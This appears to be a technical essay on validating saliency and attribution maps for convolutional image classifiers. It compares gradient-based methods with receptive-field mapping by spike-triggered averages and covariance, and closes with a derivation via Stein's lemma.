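# Validating saliency and attribution maps for convolutional image classifiers with receptive-field mapping

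## Receptive fields, saliency maps and what would count as validating one

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position. Training sets the weights of those filters. A large network has millions of weights, so reading them will not explain why it classified a particular photograph as "gazelle". A saliency map is an attempt to explain this with an array the shape of the image that scores each pixel's importance to one number the network computes. People usually view the map as a heatmap over the photograph.

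Neuroscientists had a similar problem with cells in the visual system. They recorded a cell's responses to many stimuli and used them to infer its receptive field, the region of the visual field (and, in fuller versions, the pattern of light and dark) that drives it. The same procedure works on a network, where the experimenter can also compute exact derivatives, so it is an attractive check on saliency maps. How useful the check is depends on what the map is supposed to show and how reliable the reference it is compared with is.

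### One unit and the pixels that reach it

A unit is one scalar output inside the network: one channel of a convolutional layer at one position, or one class score. A unit in the first layer has a kernel, a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3 for each colour channel. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, sums the products, adds a constant $b$ and replaces a negative result by zero:

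$$y_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w,u} \theta_{h,w,u}\, x_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u} + b\Big)$$

The final step, $\max(0,z)$, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Sliding the kernel across the image produces the other units of the same channel, and the stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. The next layer takes these outputs as its input image. Many networks also have pooling layers, which usually keep only the largest value in each small window and discard its exact position.

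The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the set of pixels that can reach it through this wiring. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size by working backwards. If a unit depends on a stretch $r_l$ wide in layer $l$, then in the layer below it depends on a stretch of width

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width and $s_l$ the stride. Take a stack of two 3-by-3 convolutions with stride 1, a 2-by-2 pooling layer with stride 2, and one more 3-by-3 convolution. Starting from a width of 1 at the top, the recurrence gives 3, then 6, then 8, then 10, so each top unit depends on a square of 10 by 10 pixels. Without padding, the unit at position $u$ in its row covers pixels $2u$ to $2u+9$. If each convolution pads its input with one row of zeros on every side, the window starts at $2u-4$ instead,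 and units near the border have part of their field on zeros outside the picture.

Receptive field width is uninformative for deep networks. Araujo and colleagues list a width of 212 pixels for the last features of VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, and in most recent networks the field covers the entire image. Every pixel can then affect the unit, but the width doesn't show how much each one does.

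The effective receptive field is the part of the theoretical field that changes the unit's response appreciably. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure a pixel's effect by the partial derivative of the unit's response with respect to that pixel. Their central argument relies on counting the paths from each pixel to the unit. In one dimension, four layers of width-2 kernels with every weight equal to one and no ReLU give a field of five pixels. The derivatives across it are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, because more paths lead to the unit from the middle pixel than from the edge. These binomial coefficients approach a Gaussian bell as layers are added. The bell's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field becomes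 a smaller share of the theoretical one.

On a log scale, the fitted slopes in their simulations were 0.56 for the effective size and −0.43 for its share of the theoretical field, reasonably near the predicted 0.5 and −0.5. The derivation covers linear networks and random weights, and extends to ReLU networks only with extra independence assumptions. The effective field also tends to grow during training. Its border is partly a convention, since Luo and colleagues counted a pixel as inside if its value exceeded about 4.6 per cent of the value at the centre. They averaged over many inputs because the derivative in a ReLU network varies from image to image. An effective receptive field therefore describes a unit in general, whereas a saliency map usually describes its response to one image.

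### How physiologists came to map receptive fields

Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traces the term "receptive field" to Charles Sherrington, who used it in 1906 when describing the scratch reflex. Haldan Hartline applied it to vision in the late 1930s. He recorded from single optic nerve fibres of bullfrogs while shining light onto the retina. Some fibres fired when the light came on, some when it went off, and some at both times. Each fibre responded to light in a fairly fixed region of the retina, but Hartline could not draw the region's exact boundary, which depended on the light's intensity and on how far the retina had adapted. In 1953, Stephen Kuffler found that many retinal ganglion cells in cats have receptive fields with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects on firing.

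David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then moved from the retina to the cortex. From 1959 they projected bars and edges onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex. They mapped the cells they named simple by hand, marking an X where a bar of light raised the firing rate and a triangle where it lowered it. The responses of these cells roughly added up across the marked regions. Complex cells also needed a bar of the right orientation, but they had no separate regions where light raised or lowered the firing rate, so Hubel and Wiesel outlined only the area in which a bar had any effect. Later researchers replaced the hand-drawn marks with reverse correlation, which averages many random stimuli, each weighted by the response it evoked.

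Convolutional networks descend from this work. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the alternating layers of his Neocognitron (1980) on simple and complex cells, and those layers evolved into today's convolution and pooling layers. It is therefore natural to try the physiologists' methods on network units, although a unit deep in a trained network may not behave like a simple cell.

### Six saliency methods

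Write $S(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit to image $x$. The oldest of the derivative-based maps is the gradient map,

$$M(x_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate gradient saliency maps with a linear model. If the class score is $S(x) = w^T x + b$, the magnitude of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image $x_0$ it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient of $S$ at $x_0$. They take the absolute value of the gradient and keep the maximum across colour channels at each pixel, so their published maps carry no sign.

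In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the forward input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets the backward signal to zero wherever that signal is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for a network without pooling layers. The resulting map is crisp, but it is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes.

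SmoothGrad leaves the gradient alone and averages it over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging saliency maps over noisy copies of an image. They had found that the derivative at a single pixel varied widely along a short path between two images that looked identical. They preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples.

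Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, commonly a black image, and accumulates the gradient on the straight line between them:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integrated gradients scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. The method is used because the gradient alone can miss a pixel whose effect has saturated. For example, the one-pixel network $S(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the response is 1 and would be 0 for a black pixel. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the pixel a score of 1.

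Grad-CAM works on the channels of a late convolutional layer instead of on pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of channel $A_k$ to get a weight $\omega_k$, and the map is $\max(0, \sum_k \omega_k A_k)$. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, notes that the averaging rule works in practice but has little theory behind it, and that Grad-CAM's maps are fuzzy because each position in the layer summarises a region of the image.

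To make an occlusion map, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across the image and plotted how the classifier's output changed at each position (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). The method uses no derivatives, and of the six it is the closest to what a physiologist does. Its drawbacks, according to Bau, are that it takes hundreds of runs for one picture and that the patch's shape and contents are chosen arbitrarily.

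### Four claims that one map can stand for

A reader may take any of these pictures as evidence about location (which pixels affect the unit), sign (whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the response), the preferred pattern (which image would produce the strongest response), or explanation (what produced the response to this particular image). These claims differ even for a small unit. Suppose a unit receives three pixels and computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, so $x_3$ has a weight of zero. Only pixels 1 and 2 affect the response. Brightening pixel 1 raises it, and brightening pixel 2 lowers it. The preferred pattern has pixel 1 bright and pixel 2 dark. For the image $(3,1,5)$ the response is 2, which integrated gradients with a black baseline splits into +3 for pixel 1 and −1 for pixel 2.

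An unsigned gradient map for that image is $(1,1,0)$, which marks the correct pixels but omits the signs of their effects. For the image $(1,3,5)$, the unit is off and the gradient map is blank. The blank map correctly shows that small changes to this image don't affect the unit's output, but anyone who uses it to locate the pixels the unit depends on will wrongly conclude that the unit ignores all three.

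These gaps are wider in deep networks. Simonyan and colleagues computed preferred patterns separately, by searching for the image that maximises the class score minus a penalty on the image's overall size. They stress that this image represents the class rather than any particular photograph. Even a correctly computed optimum can mislead about the rest of a unit's behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise but may have a plain grey square as its computed optimum. The sign of the gradient also depends on context. Smilkov and colleagues point out that for a classifier of balls, the gradient may be positive on a white ball against a dark background and negative on a dark ball against a bright one.

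Explanation is the least well defined of the four, because it requires a baseline for comparison, and sometimes even a baseline is not enough. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost-sharing, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. No experiment on the function would settle the choice, because the two methods do not differ on the function's value at any input.

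A test has to match the claim it is meant to support. A comparison that starts by taking absolute values cannot detect that every sign in a map is reversed. Fu mapped units with light and dark bars but added a white bar to the map in both cases, so that opposite bars would not cancel. This is a sensible way to outline a region, but agreement with the outline is evidence only that a saliency map has the right location.

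### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

For years, researchers usually tested saliency maps by looking at them. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no ground truth, inspected 200 images and asked, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. But a map should show whether the network uses the background. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalls a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map of that classifier would fail the visual test because it highlights the snow, while a wrong map that traces the animal would pass.

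Leavitt and Morcos argue more generally that an interpretability claim must be falsifiable, meaning that somebody must state beforehand which result would count against it. A heatmap with bright spots on a cat's ears suggests that the network relies on ears, but it can't be evidence either way unless someone can say how the map would look if the network did not. They also think that vivid images make the problem worse, because they make people feel they understand the network whether or not the images are faithful to it.

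The best evidence they cite is a control experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the network or its training data. In many cases the two looked very similar. Edges attract human attention anyway, so viewers would like a method's maps even if it did little more than find edges. The same study also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, which barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation.

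Leavitt and Morcos also cite two user studies. In one, saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers, and in the other they helped only weakly. These studies seem less telling because they test whether maps are useful more than whether they are accurate. A perfectly accurate map might still not help a person guess what the network will do next. The case for requiring a control and a stated prediction does not depend on these studies.

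### Three standards of comparison

If looking will not do, the map has to face something else, and the candidates differ a good deal in what they can prove.

A reference map is another estimate, treated as correct for the comparison. Fu compared bar-based maps with natural images, guided backpropagation, gradient ascent and occlusion under the heading of "ground truth", and the quotation marks are appropriate because these references are fallible too. If two maps address the same claim and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two methods would fail in different ways. A gradient map and SmoothGrad are built from the same derivatives, so a match between them is weak evidence that either is correct. A match between a gradient map and a map built purely from stimuli and responses is stronger evidence, unless the two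 must coincide mathematically.

Another standard is a property that every correct map must have. Some of these properties follow from the network's wiring. For example, a pixel outside the theoretical receptive field must score zero. This is a case of a broader axiom that any input with no effect on the function must score zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b) and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls "dummy". Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internals differ. The gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad satisfy it. Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for a feature if the image and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The gradient fails it in the saturated one-pixel example, and guided backpropagation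 fails it too.

Whether an axiom applies to a saliency map depends on what the map is meant to show. Sensitivity(a) is defined relative to a baseline, so it applies to maps meant to explain a response. A gradient map shows the local slope, so a value of zero where the response is flat is correct, even if the map fails Sensitivity(a).

Failing a relevant axiom refutes a map, but satisfying the axioms does little to validate it. Wang and colleagues call the axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient. A method that scored every pixel of every image zero would satisfy Sensitivity(b), implementation invariance and several others, though not completeness. Sensitivity(b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together still allow a separate method for every path from baseline to image. Also requiring equal scores for interchangeable inputs singles out the straight-line path, but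 leaves the choice of baseline open.

The remaining standard is constructed ground truth, meaning a network or set of images built so that the right answer is known. The three-pixel unit above is a small example. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: unnatural images produced by altering pixels, a network that behaves oddly, and a bad attribution method. If the builder knows what the network computes, a bad map can no longer be blamed on odd behaviour by the network. But the network has to be simple enough for its builder to know this, and a method that recovers a planted answer there may still go wrong on a unit produced by training.

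## How reverse correlation measures a unit's receptive field

Reverse correlation builds a reference map using only images and the unit's responses, so the experimenter does not have to guess in advance which edges or shapes the unit prefers. For one class of units, the map provably converges to the correct receptive field. This class includes the units in a network's first layer, so anyone can test the method by comparing their maps with the trained kernels.

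### From noise images to a map

Draw $N$ noise images, taking every pixel independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on mid-grey. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, as a list of $d$ deviations from mid-grey, run it through the network and record the unit's activation $y_i$. The spike-triggered average (STA) is the mean image, with each image weighted by its response:

$$a = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, x_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

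In physiology, $y_i$ is the number of spikes that follow a stimulus, so the formula averages the stimuli that made the cell fire. For a network unit, $y_i$ is the activation.

The STA of the three-pixel unit $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ can be computed by hand if each pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$. The unit responds to only two of the eight possible images, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,-1,-1)$, with an activation of 2 each time, and their average is $(1,-1,0)$. Pixel 3 cancels because it is bright in one image and dark in the other. With enough samples, Gaussian noise gives $(0.89,-0.89,0)$, which is the same pattern at a different scale. The STA is evidence about the location and sign of the pixels' influence on the unit, but it can't explain the response to any one photograph because it averages over many images. Because of that averaging, a single image that leaves the unit off does not make the STA zero,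 whereas the unit's gradient map for that image is zero.

Dividing by the total response is safe for a ReLU unit because its activations are never negative. A class score can be positive or negative, so its total may be close to zero. The average of $(y_i - \bar y)\,x_i$, where $\bar y$ is the mean response, has the same shape and avoids dividing by the total.

Reverse correlation is easier to apply to a feedforward network than to a cell, because the network carries nothing over from one image to the next and always gives the same image the same activation. A cell's firing depends on its input over the last fraction of a second, so each stimulus is a short film. In an example from Chichilnisky's *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (2001), a stimulus with 256 display pixels, three colours and 15 time steps contains 11,520 numbers. Spikes are also partly random, and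 they interfere with one another. In *What causes a neuron to spike?* (2008), Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated a standard model neuron that accumulates input current through a leak, fires at a threshold and resets. Its true filter is an exponential decay, but the STA had a different shape because every spike wipes the accumulated current. They recovered the exponential only by restricting the analysis to spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence and then examining the covariance of the stimuli.

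### When the average is the filter

The proof concerns the linear-nonlinear model, a unit that applies one linear filter $w$ to the image and then one fixed function $f$ to the result:

$$y = f(w \cdot x)$$

A first-layer convolutional unit fits this exactly, since its kernel is $w$ and $f$ adds the constant and applies the ReLU. Chichilnisky shows that the STA of such a unit is proportional to $w$ if the noise is spherically symmetric, meaning that an image's probability depends only on its overall contrast (the length of the vector $x$).

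Each noise image $x$ has a mirror image $x^*$, its reflection about the line through $w$. The two have the same length, so they are equally likely to occur. They also have the same dot product with $w$, so the unit responds equally strongly to both, and they enter the average with equal weight. Their components perpendicular to $w$ cancel, leaving a multiple of $w$. This holds for every such pair, so the whole average is a multiple of $w$.

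The function $f$ can be almost anything, and Paninski (2003) points out in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* that it need not even be continuous. But the response-weighted mean of $w \cdot x$ must not be zero, as it is for a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

The STA does not determine the filter's scale, since doubling $w$ and halving the sensitivity of $f$ changes no response. To recover $f$, Chichilnisky computes $a \cdot x$ for every stimulus, groups stimuli with similar values and averages the responses in each group. The resulting curves for two macaque retinal ganglion cells grew steeper as $a \cdot x$ increased. The same plot can also test whether a linear-nonlinear model fits a network unit. Activations contain no randomness, so the points for a linear-nonlinear unit should fall on a single curve, and any scatter beyond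 what sampling error in $a$ would produce means that one filter is not enough to describe the unit.

Noise with independent pixels is spherically symmetric only if the pixels are Gaussian, which rules out black-and-white checkerboards and uniformly distributed pixels. Paninski proves that for any distribution without this symmetry there is some $f$ for which the STA converges to the wrong filter as the number of images grows. For example, suppose a ReLU unit computes $\max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and each pixel is $+1$ or $-1$. The unit responds only to $(1,1)$, so its STA is $(1,1)$, although pixel 1 has twice the weight of pixel 2. If the constant is $+1$ instead of $-1$, the STA gives pixel 1 three times the weight of pixel 2. Gaussian noise gives the correct ratio of two to one in both cases. The errors are this large because the unit has only two pixels. They shrink when a unit sums many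 pixels of comparable weight, because such a sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual pixels.

Physiologists are also limited by their screens, which cannot show a brightness below zero. Chichilnisky used noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts the limits about three standard deviations from the mean. A network accepts any number as a pixel value, so the experimenter does not need to clip the noise. With Gaussian noise, the same average is also proportional to the mean of the unit's gradient maps over the noise images.

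### Correlated pixels and whitening

White noise almost never contains anything resembling an eye or a wheel, so a unit deep in the network may barely respond to it. Smoother noise or real photographs drive such units better, but their neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the STA at one pixel also reflects the effect of its neighbours. For example, if a linear unit depends only on pixel 1, and pixel 2 has a correlation of 0.5 with pixel 1, the STA is proportional to $(1, 0.5)$. Using this STA as a reference would penalise a saliency map that correctly ignored pixel 2.

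For Gaussian stimuli with covariance matrix $C$, the STA of a linear-nonlinear unit is proportional to $Cw$ instead of $w$, so multiplying by the inverse of $C$ repairs it. In the example this turns $(1,0.5)$ back into $(1,0)$. If the images form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the responses form a column $y$, the whitened STA is

$$a_w = \frac{N}{\sum_i y_i}\,(X^T X)^{-1} X^T y$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is ordinary least-squares regression, which finds the pixel weights that best predict the responses with a linear formula. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (Rajan, Marre and Tkačik, 2018) gives the same inverse-covariance correction for correlated noise.

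Whitening removes correlations but does not restore symmetry. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, simulated a rectifying neuron with the two-number filter $(0.3,-0.15)$. The plain STA recovered the filter from Gaussian white noise, and the whitened STA recovered it from correlated Gaussian noise. They then tried independent values from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side only. The STA pointed in the wrong direction, and whitening did not correct it because there were no correlations to remove. Weighting each stimulus by how rare it was among stimuli of the same vector length did correct it. This weighting requires estimating the whole stimulus distribution, which is feasible for two numbers but much harder for thousands of pixels. Natural images are both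 correlated and asymmetric, so a whitened STA computed from photographs can still be biased.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance can also make the estimate very noisy, because it amplifies the directions in which the stimuli vary least. For natural stimuli, the variances can differ by several orders of magnitude. Lesica and colleagues therefore keep only the directions that account for most of the variance. In photographs the discarded directions are mainly fine detail, so a map made this way is smoother than the unit's real filter. The size of the covariance matrix is also an obstacle, since for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels it has about 22.7 billion entries.

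### Shuffled responses and the cost in images

An STA computed from a finite number of noise images always contains some pattern by chance. To measure how large these chance values can get, the experimenter shuffles the responses so that each image is paired with the activation from another image, recomputes the STA, and repeats this a few hundred times. Shuffling keeps the same images and activations but destroys the link between them. The significance threshold has to account for the number of values in the map, because a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate will mark about 1,500 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by chance. To avoid this, the experimenter compares the real map with the largest value in each shuffled map.

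When a unit's theoretical receptive field is smaller than the image, pixels outside the field can't affect the unit, so anything the STA contains there is sampling error. This provides another control without extra measurements.

How many images are enough follows from a short calculation. Take a linear unit with the same weight $w$ on all $d$ pixels, and noise of variance 1. The estimate for pixel $j$ is the average of $y\,x_j$, where $y = w(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$. Its expected value is $w$, as it should be. But each term also contains the contributions of the other $d-1$ pixels, which are irrelevant to pixel $j$ and act as noise. A single term has variance $w^2(d+1)$, so averaging $N$ of them leaves a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{(d+1)/N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio at each pixel is therefore

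$$\frac{w}{w\sqrt{(d+1)/N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}$$

With $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$, a ratio of 10 requires about 15 million images. A ReLU with no added constant turns the unit off for half of the images, which raises the requirement to about 30 million, or about 20 million if the experimenter first subtracts the mean response. Paninski obtains the same scaling for linear-nonlinear neurons in general, with the angle between the STA and the true filter shrinking as $\sqrt{d-1}$ divided by the square root of the number of spikes.

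A ratio of 10 is a demanding target, since it gives the estimated map a correlation of 0.995 with the true filter. A ratio of 3 gives 0.95 and needs about 1.4 million images. The relevant $d$ is also the number of pixels in the unit's field, not in the whole image. A ratio of 10 would therefore take 30,000 colour images for the small network in the previous section, whose top units each depend on a square of 10 by 10 pixels. It would take 13.5 million for the last features of VGG-16, whose field is 212 pixels wide. If a unit relies mostly on the middle of its field, those pixels become distinguishable from the noise with fewer images than the faint ones at the edge.

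For an exactly linear unit, regression needs only 150,529 images instead of 15 million. The unit's responses contain no randomness, so $d+1$ different noise images determine every weight and the constant. When a unit is nonlinear, the part of its response that no linear formula can predict behaves like noise, and the experimenter must again average over many images to reduce it.

### Spike-triggered covariance

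The STA uses only the mean of the response-weighted images. Spike-triggered covariance (STC) uses their spread, and can find directions that change the response whatever their sign. First compute the covariance of the images around the STA, again weighted by response, and then subtract the ordinary covariance $C$ of all the noise images:

$$\Delta C = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - a)(x_i - a)^T}{\sum_i y_i} - C$$

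The eigenvectors of $\Delta C$ are image-shaped patterns. An eigenvalue near zero means that the response-weighted images vary along that pattern about as much as the noise does, so STC gives no evidence that the unit depends on it. A positive eigenvalue means that they vary more than the noise, and a negative one means that they vary less. For example, a unit that computes $|x_1|$, which is the sum of two ReLUs, has an STA of zero. With noise of variance 1, the response-weighted variance of pixel 1 is 2, while every other pixel keeps a variance of 1. $\Delta C$ therefore has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and its eigenvector is non-zero only at pixel 1.

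If the noise is Gaussian and the response depends on $K$ linear filters, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall state that $\Delta C$ has exactly $K$ non-zero eigenvalues and that their eigenvectors span the same space as the filters. Special nonlinearities can still leave the variance along some direction unchanged, and Paninski excludes these with an explicit condition. The eigenvectors need not match the individual filters, because they are orthogonal and have arbitrary sign, whereas a network's filters need not be orthogonal. STC therefore identifies a set of patterns that matter jointly, which is hard to compare with a pixel-by-pixel saliency map.

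With finite data, every eigenvalue differs a little from zero. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall plotted the eigenvalues against the number of spikes, with a reference line falling as one over the square root of that number. Eigenvalues due only to noise kept falling, while real ones levelled off. Shuffling the responses gives a comparable test at a fixed number of images.

STC also has a stricter stimulus requirement, because the noise must be Gaussian and not just spherically symmetric. Paninski describes combinations of spherically symmetric noise and a nonlinearity for which the STC estimate, even with unlimited data, is at right angles to the true filter. According to Rajan and colleagues, physiologists can usually fit no more than about three filters together with the nonlinearity that combines them, although studies that estimated the filters alone have found as many as 14.

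### White noise and trained classifiers

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied these methods to image classifiers. Their main tool was the classification image, which Albert Ahumada introduced to the study of human vision in 1996. An observer sees one of two signals buried in noise and has to say which it was. If $\bar n^{sr}$ is the average noise on trials with signal $s$ and answer $r$, the classification image is

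$$c = (\bar n^{12} + \bar n^{22}) - (\bar n^{11} + \bar n^{21})$$

A classification image is the noise that pushed the observer towards answer 2 minus the noise that pushed the observer towards answer 1. For a network with ten classes, Borji and Lin fed in pure noise and averaged the images that the network assigned to each class. Each average is a spike-triggered average (STA) in which the response is 1 when the network chooses that class and 0 otherwise, so computing it requires no access to scores or gradients.

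One experiment passed one million noise images of 28 by 28 pixels through a small convolutional network that classified MNIST handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy, then averaged the images the network assigned to each digit. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye. Using the averages as templates, and assigning each test digit to the template with which it had the largest dot product, gave 25.8 per cent accuracy, against 10 per cent by chance. The same procedure applied to logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, produced templates that looked nothing like digits but classified 47.6 per cent of test digits correctly, so a template's resemblance to a digit was evidently a poor guide to its accuracy.

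Logistic regression is the more instructive case because its true templates, the weights $w_k$, are available. The model gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ and chooses the class with the highest score. Using the weights alone as templates gave 83.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.46 per cent for the full classifier, presumably because the templates leave out the constants $b_k$. So noise analysis of this linear model, with over a thousand images per pixel, lost much of the accuracy that its weights could deliver.

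The estimated templates differ from the true ones because the experiment recorded only the winning class, not the scores. Class $k$ wins when its score beats nine others, so the response depends on nine differences between filters, and the average winning image is a mixture of those differences rather than $w_k$ itself. Nonlinear scores cannot explain the mismatch, because the scores are linear. A million images should also have been enough if the experiment had recorded scores. For 784 pixels of Gaussian noise and equal weights, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 36, and the estimated templates would match the true ones almost perfectly.

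Uneven sampling probably added to the loss, because networks do not divide noise images equally among their classes. The MNIST network classified most of them as 8, and in a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, one class received 484,047 of a million noise images while another received three. An average of three images is nearly all noise, and its large random values also distort a comparison by dot product. Borji and Lin did not separate these causes. The gap between 47.6 and 83.8 per cent is therefore better explained by the use of labels alone than by a failure of the STA.

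Results on photographs were weaker. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, the templates reached 23.71 per cent accuracy and did not resemble their classes. Averaging the training photographs of each class gave 28.69 per cent. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Borji and Lin replaced white noise with random mixtures of Gabor wavelets, small striped patches that fade out at the edges, in proportions taken from CIFAR-10 photographs. They presented a million of these at 32 by 32 pixels to networks trained at 224 by 224. Templates from ResNet152 classified 90 of 50,000 images correctly (0.18 per cent), where guessing would get 50 (0.1 per cent). The network never chose 564 of the classes, so those had no template. DenseNet201 assigned all the noise images to just two classes, and the templates from VGG-19 did worse than chance.

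Structured noise also makes the results harder to interpret. Mixtures of wavelets fitted to MNIST digits raised the accuracy on MNIST from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent, but the equivalent mixtures for CIFAR-10 lowered it slightly. When the stimuli came from a briefly trained autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, about 100 were enough to produce a recognisable digit. But those stimuli already contained faint digits, so their average will look somewhat like a digit whatever the classifier does. Shuffling the labels would show how much of the resemblance came from the autoencoder.

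Two other experiments come closer to a validation. In one, Borji and Lin gave a network a known feature to learn by drawing a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half of the training zeros and relabelling those zeros as ones. The classification images showed strong activity at the patch's location, and a second patch on the digit 8 gave the same result. The average gradient of the training loss showed the patch only faintly. That comparison is not quite fair to gradients, since they averaged the gradient over training digits and the classification image over noise.

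The other experiment computed STAs for single units inside the networks, using a million random patterns. For first-layer units, Borji and Lin report that the STAs were exactly the same as the trained kernels. This is expected from the proof, because each of these units is a linear-nonlinear unit with only about 25 inputs, and a million images give a signal-to-noise ratio near 200. The match is therefore a good check that the procedure works, but a weak test of anything else. In deeper layers the STAs showed oriented edges and similar structure, but those units have no pixel-space kernel to compare them with. For CIFAR-10, Borji and Lin also had to replace the network's ReLUs with the smooth function tanh, because some ReLU filters were dead, and a response-weighted average can't be computed for a unit that never responds.

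### A recent use of the STA

Neuroscientists now routinely use the STA on network units. In *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) trained a network without labels on patches of natural images. Its two layers of model neurons were meant to correspond to V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex. They mapped the units with 128,000 Gaussian noise images whose pixels had the same mean and spread as those of the natural patches. The patches measure 40 by 40 pixels, so the equal-weight formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9.

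Csikor and colleagues applied the same method to CORnet-Z, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet whose blocks correspond to successive visual areas. Because a convolutional layer repeats each filter at every position, mapping one unit from each of the 64 channels covered the whole layer. Units in the first convolution had STAs resembling Gabor filters, while units after pooling had more complex STAs. The researchers used this difference to decide which layer to compare with their own model. They also used the STAs to select the 20 most sharply localised and oriented units, so they could align optical illusions with each unit's preferred position and angle.

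In Csikor and colleagues' own model, the first layer gave clean, localised, oriented STAs, but the second layer gave STAs with no noticeable structure. The second layer still encoded texture, since a linear classifier using it could identify which of 15 texture families an image came from with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 19 per cent using the first layer. They then used STC to look for what drove the second-layer units, and needed 100 million noise images before a pattern became visible, even though the input was only 1,600 pixels.

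## Why reverse correlation and the averaged gradient give the same map

SmoothGrad averages a unit's derivatives, while reverse correlation averages stimuli weighted by the unit's responses. When the noise is Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that these two averages are equal whatever the network computes, so agreement between the maps doesn't independently confirm either one.

### Stein's lemma

Add Gaussian noise $\delta$, with mean zero and covariance $C$, to an image $x_0$, and let $S$ be the unit's response. The lemma is

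$$\mathrm{cov}\big(\delta,\ S(x_0+\delta)\big) = C\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla S(x_0+\delta)\big]$$

To prove it, start with one pixel and noise of variance 1. The Gaussian density $p(\delta)$ has the derivative $-\delta\,p(\delta)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb E[\delta S] = \int \delta\, S\, p\, d\delta = -\int S\, p'\, d\delta = \int S'\, p\, d\delta = \mathbb E[S']$$

The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian's tails shrink far faster than a ReLU network's response can grow. The left-hand side is the covariance because $\delta$ has mean zero. With many independent pixels, the same step applies to each pixel with the others held fixed. For correlated noise, we can write $\delta = Az$, where $z$ has independent entries of variance 1 and $AA^T = C$. As a function of $z$, the response has gradient $A^T\nabla S$, so $\mathbb E[zS] = A^T\,\mathbb E[\nabla S]$. Multiplying both sides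 by $A$ gives the lemma.

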